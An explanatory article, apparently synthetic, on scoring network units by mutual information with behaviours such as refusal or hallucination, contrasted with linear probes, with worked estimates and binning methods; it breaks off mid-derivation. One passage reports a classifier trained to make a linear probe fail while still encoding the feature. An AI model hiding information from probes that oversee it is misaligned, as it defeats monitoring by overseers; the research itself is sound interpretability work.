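# Mutual information screening of network units for nonlinear links to model behaviour, compared with linear probes

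## Units, behaviours, linear probes and mutual information

Mutual information screening searches a trained neural network for internal parts whose activity is associated with a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request or answering wrongly. A researcher collects examples in which the network did and did not behave that way and records every part's activity on each one. The researcher then scores each part by how much, on average, knowing its activity reduces uncertainty about whether the behaviour occurs, and studies the highest-scoring parts more closely. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, use the method as an alternative to simpler linear methods. Its usefulness depends on whether rankings made from limited data are reliable and whether it finds parts that linear methods miss.

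### Units

A unit is any single number inside the network that a researcher can read while the network runs. In language models, the obvious candidates are neurons. Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass along a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and writes its output back to the stream. The numbers immediately after the nonlinear function are the MLP neurons' activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use "neuron" only for units at this point in the network. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models, which has 12,288 neurons in its smallest model and 524,288 in the largest they used.

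One neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text, and this drove many researchers to a different unit, the latent of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activation vector $\boldsymbol{x}$ as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token:

$$\boldsymbol{h} = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\boldsymbol{x} + \boldsymbol{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

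Each entry of $\boldsymbol{h}$ is one latent, and the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct $\boldsymbol{x}$ from the few latents that are active. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents for a single layer of the model Gemma-2-9B. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which studies models that control robots, uses only 2,048 latents.

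A unit can also be a direction, meaning a fixed vector $\boldsymbol{u}$, with the projection $\boldsymbol{u}\cdot\boldsymbol{x}$ as its activation. Researchers have to choose $\boldsymbol{u}$, usually by training it on labelled examples. The raw coordinates of the residual stream are poor candidates because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the model should work just as well if they were all rotated.

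Researchers disagree about which unit to prefer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. A post by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports a less encouraging result for neurons. To leave its predictions almost unchanged, the largest Gemma 3 model must keep about twenty times as many neurons on each token as the smallest. Screening is computed the same way for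 any unit, but because it scores units one at a time, it works best when a behaviour depends on few of them.

### Behaviours as labels

Screening needs a label for every example: 1 if the target behaviour occurred, 0 if it did not. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled examples for hallucination, meaning a plausible answer that is false. They asked a model trivia questions and used random sampling to generate ten answers to each. They kept a question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, and they did not count "I don't know" as wrong. This left 1,000 questions of each kind. The filter excludes lucky guesses and slips from the labels, but it also removes every question the model answers inconsistently, so screening would miss a unit that matters only in those cases.

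Other behaviours already have a label, such as whether a robot completed its task. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* relates the outcomes of 500 task attempts to the model's activations.

Most probing studies label the input rather than the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to features such as French text or Python code. The 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues include one on whether a headline ran on a front page, and Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, labelled hospital records by diagnostic code. Unlike an input label, a behaviour label depends on the model and even on the sampling settings. It also reflects properties of the input. If a model often errs on questions about obscure chemistry, a neuron that merely responds to chemistry will look like an error neuron.

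A unit has an activation on every token, so before scoring, these must be reduced to one number per example. Kantamneni and colleagues use the activation on the last token of the prompt in their main experiments. For whole passages, Gurnee and colleagues average over the tokens. Gao and colleagues average over the answer tokens, and instead of the raw activation they use the size of the neuron's contribution to the layer's output divided by the size of the whole output. This ratio has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish strongly positive activations from strongly negative ones.

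### Linear scores and linear probes

Write $x_{ij}$ for the activation of unit $j$ on example $i$, and $y_i$ for the label. The mean-difference score subtracts the unit's average activation without the behaviour from its average with it:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} x_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} x_{ij}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ count the examples of each sort. Researchers rank units by its absolute value. Kantamneni and colleagues pick their autoencoder latents this way. The score favours units that simply have large activations, and correlation corrects for that by dividing out the spread:

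$$r_j = \frac{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}} = \Delta_j\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{s_j}$$

Here $p$ is the share of examples with the behaviour and $s_j$ is the unit's standard deviation. The right-hand form holds because the label takes only two values. It shows that the correlation is the difference in means divided by $s_j$, times a factor that is the same for all units. If the two means are equal, both scores are zero, however much the two groups differ in other ways.

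A linear probe is a classifier that adds up activations with a weight on each and turns the sum into a probability:

$$\Pr(y=1\mid \boldsymbol{x}) = \sigma\Big(b+\sum_j \theta_j x_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training finds the weights $\theta_j$ that make the observed labels most probable, often with a penalty on large weights. Gao and colleagues used all of a model's neurons as inputs, with the penalty $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, which drives most weights to exactly zero. Typically fewer than 0.1% of neurons had a positive weight.

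Probing a whole layer differs from scoring its units one by one because a neuron's weight in a probe depends on which other neurons are included. Two neurons that carry the same signal may share the weight, or one may get none, though each would score well alone. Neurons can also be weak predictors individually but informative together. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron by comparing true and false completions of factual statements. Probes with only a few neurons did badly, and accuracy kept rising up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% on the best layer. A list of the top single units would be a poor guide to information spread that widely.

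### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a behaviour that occurs with probability $p$ it is

$$H(Y) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the unit is the bit (with natural logarithms, the nat, about 1.44 bits). Effenberger (2013), in *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience*, explains it through yes-or-no questions: a fair coin has an entropy of one bit because one question settles how it fell. A behaviour that always or never occurs has an entropy of zero.

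Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once the activation $X$ is known, and mutual information is the reduction:

$$H(Y\mid X) = -\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2 p(y\mid x)$$

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y)-H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

For an activation that varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum over $x$.

A small case is easy to do by hand. Effenberger gives a table of joint probabilities for two abstract events. With a unit and a behaviour in their place, it reads:

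| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Unit silent | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The behaviour has an overall probability of 0.45, so its entropy is 0.993 bits. When the unit is active, the probability is 0.25/0.30, or 83%, and the entropy falls to 0.650 bits. When the unit is silent, the probability is 0.20/0.70, or 29%, and the entropy is 0.863 bits. The weighted average of these two entropies is 0.30 × 0.650 + 0.70 × 0.863 = 0.799 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.993 − 0.799 = 0.194 bits, about a fifth of the behaviour's entropy. The second formula gives the same answer by adding the contributions of the four cells, 0.222 − 0.086 − 0.131 + 0.189. The total is never negative, even when some cells contribute negative terms.

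The total is zero only when $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y)$ for every combination, which means the unit and behaviour are independent. This is because mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the actual joint distribution and the one that independence would produce, and this divergence is zero only if the two are identical. Correlation can be zero even when the unit and behaviour are dependent, for example when the dependence is U-shaped, with the behaviour common at both extremes of the activation and rare in the middle.

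In the table above, though, mutual information has no such advantage. The mean difference there is 0.46 and the correlation is 0.50, and whenever unit and label both take only two values, all three scores are zero in exactly the same cases. Some researchers do reduce units to on and off. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), for example, computes the mutual information between whether a latent fires and which of two datasets an input came from. Such a screen can rank units differently from a linear score on the same on-off values, but it can't detect a dependence that the linear score misses, because it discards the size of the activation.

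Mutual information also stays the same under any one-to-one rescaling. After multiplying a unit's activations by ten, or cubing them, each new value still corresponds to exactly one old value, so the remaining uncertainty about the label doesn't change. In contrast, multiplying by ten makes the mean difference ten times larger, and cubing changes the correlation. The invariance of mutual information is useful when a screen compares units from different layers, whose activations may have different scales. Steps that merge values, such as rounding or dropping the sign, can lower the mutual information but never raise it.

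Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so a unit's mutual information with a label can't exceed the label's own entropy. This limit is 1 bit for a behaviour seen in half the examples, 0.47 bits for one seen in 10%, and about 0.08 bits for one seen in 1%. The mix of examples therefore affects every score. For example, a unit that fires in 60% of cases with the behaviour and 10% of cases without it has 0.21 bits of mutual information with the label in a balanced dataset like that of Gao and colleagues, but 0.01 bits if the behaviour occurs in 1% of examples. This makes scores for different behaviours hard to compare unless the researcher divides each by the entropy of its label.

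### The task and the procedure

The task is to rank all the units of a network by how strongly they depend on the behaviour, whatever the shape of the dependence, using a few hundred to a few thousand labelled examples. Knauer and Rodner did this for input labels, ranking units in a model for tabular data by their estimated mutual information with each diagnostic code. Gao and colleagues had 2,000 questions. With that many examples, a screen of the Pythia model with 524,288 neurons would have about 260 units per example. The researcher must estimate the unknown probabilities in the formulas from the sample, and with hundreds of thousands of units to estimate them for, some useless units will score well by chance.

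The procedure runs in this order:

1. Define the behaviour, write down a rule that labels each run of the model 1 or 0, and collect enough runs of both sorts.
2. Record one activation per unit per run, from the last token or from an average over the relevant tokens.
3. Estimate each unit's mutual information with the label, allowing for the tendency of simple estimates to come out too high in small samples.
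4. Rank the units and keep the top scorers. Under certain conditions a theorem guarantees that, with enough data, the kept set includes every unit that matters.
5. Shuffle the labels and score the units again, to learn how high scores climb by chance, and set a cutoff that takes account of how many units were in the running.
6. Check the survivors on fresh examples, then change their activations while the model runs and see whether the behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues did this by multiplying the activations of their selected neurons by factors between 0 and 3.

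## Dependence that linear scores and linear probes miss

A unit can predict a behaviour well even if its average activation is the same whether or not the behaviour occurs. Suppose a unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the behaviour occurs with probability 0.8 when the unit is at −1 or 1 and 0.2 when it is at 0. The behaviour occurs in half of all examples. When it does, the unit is at −1 in 40% of cases, at 0 in 20% and at 1 in 40%. When it doesn't, the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. The average activation is zero in both cases, so the mean-difference score and the correlation are also zero.

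The mutual information between the unit's activation and the behaviour label is 0.28 bits. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the activation reduces this to 0.72 bits, because each activation value makes one of the two labels 80% likely. Someone who knew the activation could therefore predict the behaviour correctly 80% of the time.

A linear probe trained on this unit alone fails for the same reason as the correlation. Training settles on the weight at which the probe's errors (the label minus the predicted probability) no longer correlate with the activation. If the unit's mean activation is the same with and without the behaviour, that weight is zero. Squaring the activation would fix this, because $x^2$ is 1 at both extremes and 0 in the middle, and its correlation with the behaviour is 0.6. But the researcher would have to know to square the activation, and around which centre,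 while mutual information can be used without knowing either.

Few real units would be this symmetric. If the behaviour's probability at −1 is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the correlation rises from zero to 0.14 and the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits. The correlation still greatly understates the dependence, because a straight-line relation with a correlation of 0.14 carries only about 0.015 bits. A linear screen is therefore more likely to rank a U-shaped unit much too low than to give it a score of zero.

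### Thresholds, plateaus and differences in spread

Linear scores do catch any relation that only rises or only falls. If the probability of the behaviour never drops as the activation grows, and climbs somewhere, the covariance is positive and a large enough sample will show it. This covers thresholds, where the behaviour becomes likely once the activation passes some level, and saturating relations, where the probability climbs and then levels off. How much of the dependence a linear score picks up varies a lot, as some worked cases show:

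| Relation between activation and behaviour | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| U-shape | 0 | 0.28 bits |
| Lopsided U-shape | 0.14 | 0.21 bits |
| Threshold at the median | 0.48 | 0.28 bits |
| Threshold at the 99th percentile | 0.04 | 0.01 bits |
| Plateau above the midpoint | 0.36 | 0.12 bits |
| Equal means, unequal spread | 0 | 0.13 bits |

In the threshold cases, the activations follow a bell curve and the probability of the behaviour jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at the threshold. In the plateau case, the activations are spread evenly, and the probability climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 over the lower half of their range, then stays at 0.8. A linear score loses little on the plateau, since no rescaling of the activation could raise the correlation above 0.41. It also does well when the threshold is at the median.

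The high threshold is harder because the unit matters in only 1% of examples, which makes its mutual information small. That mutual information is still about ten times that of a linear relation with the same correlation. Many real neurons have activations that are near zero most of the time and occasionally very large. This helps linear scores here, because the rare large values raise the average.

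In the last row, the activations have a standard deviation of 1 without the behaviour and 2 with it. The probability of the behaviour is again U-shaped, rising from one third at an activation of zero to 94% at 3 or −3, because values that far from zero are common only in the wider distribution.

Researchers often report a probe's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so when the score is a unit's raw activation, AUC still detects links with thresholds or plateaus. For the symmetric U-shape, however, the AUC is exactly 0.5.

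A relation can also peak at intermediate activations. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded individual components of the hidden state in Llama-3.2-3B while the model processed news stories on four topics. In the most responsive components, the activations for each topic formed a roughly bell-shaped band that had limited overlap with the others. For one component, typical business stories lay in the middle of the business band, stories resembling world news towards the lower end and technology stories towards the upper end. If other topics lie on both sides of a band, the difference in mean activation between that topic and the rest can be small even when the band is distinct. The bands also seem to affect the model's behaviour, since interventions confined to one concept's band disturbed other concepts less than silencing the whole component did, by up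 to 25 percentage points.

### A feature stored in the size of a projection

A puzzle from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, contains a clean example of a feature that linear probes miss. A small classifier takes a 384-number summary of a short text and predicts eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions food, a country or a person, each with more than 95% accuracy. On the 64 activations of its second hidden layer, linear probes have an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the eight features. For country, the linear probe's AUC is 0.487, no better than guessing, while a small MLP probe reaches 0.987.

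The classifier represents food and country along the same direction. A positive projection onto that direction indicates that a text mentions food, and a projection close to zero, on either side, indicates that it mentions a country. The squared projection alone predicts whether a text mentions a country with an AUC of 0.976. All four combinations of food and country are about equally common in the data, so the classifier isn't relying on a correlation between the two.

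A screen of the layer's 64 neurons would not have scored this direction, because a screen only scores the units on its list. One way to find the direction is to use a quadratic probe, a linear probe with the squares and products of its inputs as extra inputs. Trained on the eight directions in which the activations vary most, it reaches an AUC of 0.973. The weights on the squares and products form a symmetric matrix whose dominant eigenvector is the direction along which the probe's score curves most. That direction has an AUC of 0.944 by itself, and its cosine similarity with the linear probe's direction for food is 0.87. A shorter method would have been to compute the mutual information between country and each of the directions that linear probes had already found for the other seven features.

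A puzzle shows that this arrangement is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary networks. Training can also produce something similar on purpose. In a variant of the classifier, a linear probe learned to read country from the activations while the network learned to make that probe fail. The linear probe's AUC ended at 0.519 and an MLP probe's at 0.974, so the activations still encoded country in a form that linear probes could barely detect.

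### How a network can read both extremes

A linear probe on a whole layer can succeed where every linear score of one direction fails, if the layer contains the right neurons. A rectified neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If one such neuron reads a projection $u$ and another reads $-u$, their sum is the magnitude:

$$\max(0,u)+\max(0,-u)=|u|$$

In the toy case, one of these neurons fires only at 1 and the other only at −1. Each has a correlation of 0.35 with the behaviour, so even a linear screen would detect them, and a probe that gives them equal weights is right 80% of the time. A U-shaped relation between the residual stream and the behaviour can thus become two one-sided relations, one for each neuron that takes the stream as input.

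Later layers of the network can decode a U-shape in the same way. In the BlueDot classifier they must, because its final outputs are right about country more than 95% of the time, and each is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations passed through a sigmoid. A linear probe on that layer would therefore succeed too. The linear probe's failure is specific to an earlier layer, which is a reason to probe several layers.

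Most current language models use gated neurons, for which the construction is even neater. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026) explain in *GLUScope*, a gated neuron computes two projections of the residual stream, $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$, and its activation is

$$\text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}})\cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Suppose both projections of one neuron equal $u$ and both projections of another equal $-u$. Their activations are $u^2\sigma(u)$ and $u^2\sigma(-u)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Since $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)=1$, the activations add up to $u^2$, so two neurons are enough for a model to use a U-shaped feature.

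### How common two-sided units are

Gated neurons can take large values of either sign, and the two signs often have different functions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* describes a Gemma-2 neuron that is positive on code and text about negation or polarity and negative on phrases about time, such as "it wasn't until 1817". In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed treating each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. These figures depend on the minimum activation strength counted, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test them.

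There is also causal evidence for the negative side. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) chose the neurons whose inputs departed furthest from a bell curve, about 1% of each layer. Whenever the input to one of these neurons' nonlinear functions was negative, they set it to zero. Accuracy on grammar tests fell sharply. As a control, they did the same to enough other neurons to worsen overall text prediction by the same amount, which took between 20% and 50% of each layer. Grammar then stayed largely intact, and in the Llama model they tested most closely, other abilities declined more.

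However, a unit can have different functions at positive and negative activations without having a U-shaped link to a behaviour. If the behaviour depends only on the positive function, its probability rises at the positive end and is flat elsewhere, so a linear score will find it. In the toy unit, lowering the probability at −1 to 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.44. Counting only the positive activations would give 0.54, so the unrelated negative function lowers the score only a little. A linear score can also find a neuron that acts only when its activation is negative. Shone and Dunlap found such a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which contributes the name John for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

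A unit has a U-shaped relation to a labelled behaviour when strong positive and strong negative activations both make that behaviour more likely. This is most likely to happen when the label is broad. If a model refuses both weapons questions and medical questions, and one neuron is strongly positive on the first and strongly negative on the second, that neuron has a U-shaped relation to refusal overall but a simple linear relation to each kind of refusal. Mutual information can therefore reveal more nonlinear links for broad labels, such as "refused" or "answered wrongly", than for narrow ones. Broad labels also make it risky to average activations over tokens, because strong positive and strong negative activations in one passage can cancel.

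The evidence suggests that a neuron's most extreme activations matter most. Tigges and colleagues, who had located most of a neuron's influence above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd, tested this by setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on each pass. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. The test left out a block of neurons that is always on, and inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%, when those are counted. An earlier paper by Oikarinen and Weng, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, reached the opposite conclusion, attributing only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect to its highest activations. If Tigges and colleagues are right about language models, the relations worth finding resemble the high threshold in the table, at one or both ends of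 the activation range. Some ways of estimating mutual information dilute such effects.

Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights promote the word "again". Its activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, and the largest positive ones have no obvious pattern. The examples that do concern "again", such as the word "once" in "once again", occur when both projections are negative, which makes the product positive but never larger than 1.58. Because these activations are small, a linear score or a search through the strongest examples is unlikely to find the link to "again". Mutual information might find it, but activations from two positive projections fall in the same range and would make the link harder to detect.

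These findings show that networks have the components to form U-shaped units and that they use both positive and negative activations of their neurons. It is therefore plausible that linear methods miss some dependence, but the findings don't show how common U-shaped units are or that linear methods miss much.

### The case that most features are linear

Some features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days and months. On a perfect circle of seven evenly spaced days, Wednesday has the highest projection along the direction that points at it, and a mean difference detects this. Along the perpendicular direction, Wednesday's projection is zero and the other days fall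 symmetrically on either side. The mean difference there is zero, but the projection still identifies Wednesday perfectly, so it carries the label's full 0.59 bits. A linear probe given both directions uses the first.

In the best-known case of an apparently nonlinear feature, the choice of labels made the feature look nonlinear. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then used probes to read the board from its activations. Linear probes that classified each tile as black, white or empty had an error rate of at least 20%, while probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%. This gap suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

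Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the tiles from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%, above the 98.7% that nonlinear probes had reached with the old labels. They also confirmed that the model used the directions the probes found. When they shifted the activations along one of these directions to change a tile's owner, the model's predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the shift.

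Mutual information screening would have missed the original colour labels, because it scores units one at a time and the relation is visible only in pairs of units. A tile is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Since turns alternate, knowing only that a tile is "mine" gives almost no information about its colour, so a unit for "mine" has almost no mutual information with "black". The nonlinear probe succeeded because it could combine ownership with whose turn it was.

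There is also a general reason to expect linear features. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts a suggestion by Nanda and colleagues that matrix multiplication makes it easy for each neuron to pick out its own set of linear features. A neuron can therefore use a linear feature directly, whereas a U-shape requires an extra pair of neurons. This argument and the Othello result are good reasons to try linear methods first. They apply less strongly to behaviours than to inputs, because a researcher who labels refusals chooses a category that suits people, and the network may have no single feature that matches it.

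### Flexible probes and the single-unit case

More flexible probes could detect dependence that linear probes miss, but the main objection to them is that they may work out the feature for themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a layer preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so high accuracy would reflect the probe's own ability to learn the task.

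Their remedy is a control task. To test probes that identify parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the language explains the random tags, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On one layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, because it was much better at memorising the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

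Li and colleagues used a different control for Othello, a network with random weights. Their nonlinear probes were wrong at least 25% of the time on that network, so the probes themselves could not have been computing the board from the moves.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unnatural because they fix a random tag to each word, and the best model for such a task is one that only memorises. The control gives "love" the same tag every time, although in real language it can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe lets someone transmit the labels, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents them as a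 baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether a hidden state, once copied into another run of the model, will lead to success. Success depends on where in the reasoning the state comes from, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the paper's main results beat this control.

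Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice of probe part of the definition of information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that an observer is able to use, and let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$ be the lowest average value of $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the true label that any of them achieves after seeing $X$. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ be the same without $X$. Then

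$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a suitable family of linear predictors for a numerical $Y$, it equals, up to a constant, $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear regression explains. For the toy unit, logistic predictors based on $x$ give zero bits, and adding $x^2$ gives the full 0.28. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with its sender's plans, although a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message increases the usable information but can't increase the mutual information.

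Viewed as a probe, mutual information is the most flexible one possible, and this flexibility is a serious problem when measuring a whole layer. An early layer that preserves the text has as much mutual information with any label as the text itself, whether or not the network has computed anything relevant.

The objection is much weaker for a single unit. A probe on one unit can only fit a curve to its activation, so it can't combine two features as the nonlinear Othello probes did. If the researcher sorts activations into ten intervals, the probe is a list of ten probabilities, far too few to memorise random tags for thousands of words. In theory a single real number could encode an entire text in its decimal places, but no estimate from a few thousand examples would detect that, and the next layer couldn't decode it either. The next layer can decode a U-shaped dependence with two neurons,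 so the network itself could use that information.

The objection applies again when the unit is a direction that the researcher fitted to the same label. A direction in a large model has thousands of adjustable weights, and choosing them is a form of probing even if the final score uses only one number per example. Such a direction needs a control task, or at least a score on examples not used in the fitting. The food direction in the BlueDot puzzle is safer because its weights came from the food labels and were not fitted to country.

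## Estimating mutual information by binning activations

The simplest way to estimate a unit's mutual information with a behaviour is to divide the unit's activations into bins and count how often the behaviour occurs in each. Suppose there are $n$ examples, $r$ bins and $s$ possible labels, where $s$ is 2 for a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose the cut points between bins and replace each activation with the number of its bin.
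2. Count the examples for every combination of bin and label. Write $n_{ij}$ for the number in bin $i$ with label $j$, $b_i$ for the total in the bin and $m_j$ for the total with the label.
3. Put the observed shares into the formula for mutual information as if they were the true probabilities:

$$\hat I=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\frac{n_{ij}}{n}\log_2\frac{n\,n_{ij}}{b_i\,m_j}$$

The result is the plug-in estimate. Empty cells contribute nothing to it.

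For example, suppose a model refuses 100 of 200 prompts, and a researcher sorts one unit's activations into four bins of 50:

| | Bin 1 (lowest) | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 (highest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 100 |
| Complied | 15 | 35 | 35 | 15 | 100 |

Each cell with 35 examples contributes $0.175\log_2 1.4$, or 0.085 bits, and each cell with 15 contributes $0.075\log_2 0.6$, or −0.055 bits. The eight cells add up to 0.119 bits. The relation is U-shaped, but reordering the columns would not change the estimate.

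Merging different activations into one bin can hide information that the unit carries, making the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high when there are few examples, because chance differences between bins then look like information.

### Equal-width and equal-frequency bins

Equal-width bins divide the range between the smallest and largest activation into intervals of the same length. They work badly for units whose activations are usually small and occasionally very large. Suppose 99% of a unit's activations lie between 0 and 1 and the largest is 20. Ten equal-width bins are each 2 wide, and the first holds at least 99% of the examples. If the behaviour occurred exactly when the activation was above its median, the true mutual information would be 1 bit, but the estimate from these bins would be only about 0.01 bits.

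Equal-frequency bins put the cut points at percentiles, so each bin holds the same number of examples. In the same case, ten such bins would recover the full bit. The bin assignments depend only on the order of the activations, so the estimate, like mutual information itself, stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the order. With equal-width bins, the estimate stays the same only if the rescaling is linear.

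*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) sorts activations into eight equal-width bins for small agents trained by reinforcement learning. For a language model, it uses eight equal-frequency bins instead, because the activations are skewed and equal-width bins would waste resolution.

The choice of bins can change a study's conclusions. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) examined whether networks discard information about their inputs during training, which is called compression. Earlier work had used equal-width bins over a single range for the whole network and found no compression in networks of rectified neurons. But the largest activations differed by up to a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training, so at some stages all of a layer's activations fell into the lowest bin. When Chelombiev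 and colleagues fitted the bins to each layer at each stage, some of the networks showed compression.

### Units that are usually zero

Equal-frequency bins are impossible for a unit that is exactly zero on most examples, as sparse autoencoder latents and rectified neurons often are. If a latent is zero on 95% of examples, nine of its ten bins would have to contain only zeros, but no cut point can separate identical values. Gated neurons rarely have this problem because their activations are seldom exactly zero.

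Chelombiev and colleagues ignore repeated values when placing cut points, so each bin holds the same number of distinct values. For a latent with 1,900 zeros and 100 different positive activations, the first of ten bins would hold all the zeros and about nine of the weakest positive activations. It is cleaner to give zero its own bin and divide the positive activations into equal-frequency bins. A hundred positive activations could fill four bins of 25, while a latent that fires only 20 times might need a single "on" bin.

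*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a single "on" bin for every latent. It measures how much one latent's firing reveals about another's, and uses the results to group latents into 814 clusters. On-off values are enough for this clustering, but in a screen for nonlinear links to behaviour they would hide any U-shape or plateau among the positive activations.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

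Suppose a unit's activation is unrelated to refusal, and the model refuses 100 of 200 prompts. Four activation bins of 50 prompts should then contain 25 refusals each. In a real sample the counts might be 30, 22, 27 and 21, which gives a plug-in estimate of 0.016 bits instead of zero. Any uneven split that arises by chance raises the estimate. Averaging over many neurons doesn't remove this error, because it has the same sign for all of them, as Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) explain in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, a review for neuroscientists.

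The size of the error follows from the error in entropy. Take a variable with $K$ categories, true probabilities $p_k$ and observed shares $\hat p_k$. The plug-in entropy, in nats, splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\sum_k \hat p_k\ln\hat p_k=-\sum_k\hat p_k\ln p_k-\sum_k\hat p_k\ln\frac{\hat p_k}{p_k}$$

Over many samples, the first part averages to the true entropy. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed shares and the true probabilities. It is never negative, so the plug-in entropy is on average too low. When the sample is large, this divergence is close to half the sum of $(\hat p_k-p_k)^2/p_k$. The average of $(\hat p_k-p_k)^2$ is $p_k(1-p_k)/n$, so the average shortfall is

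$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-p_k}{n}=\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

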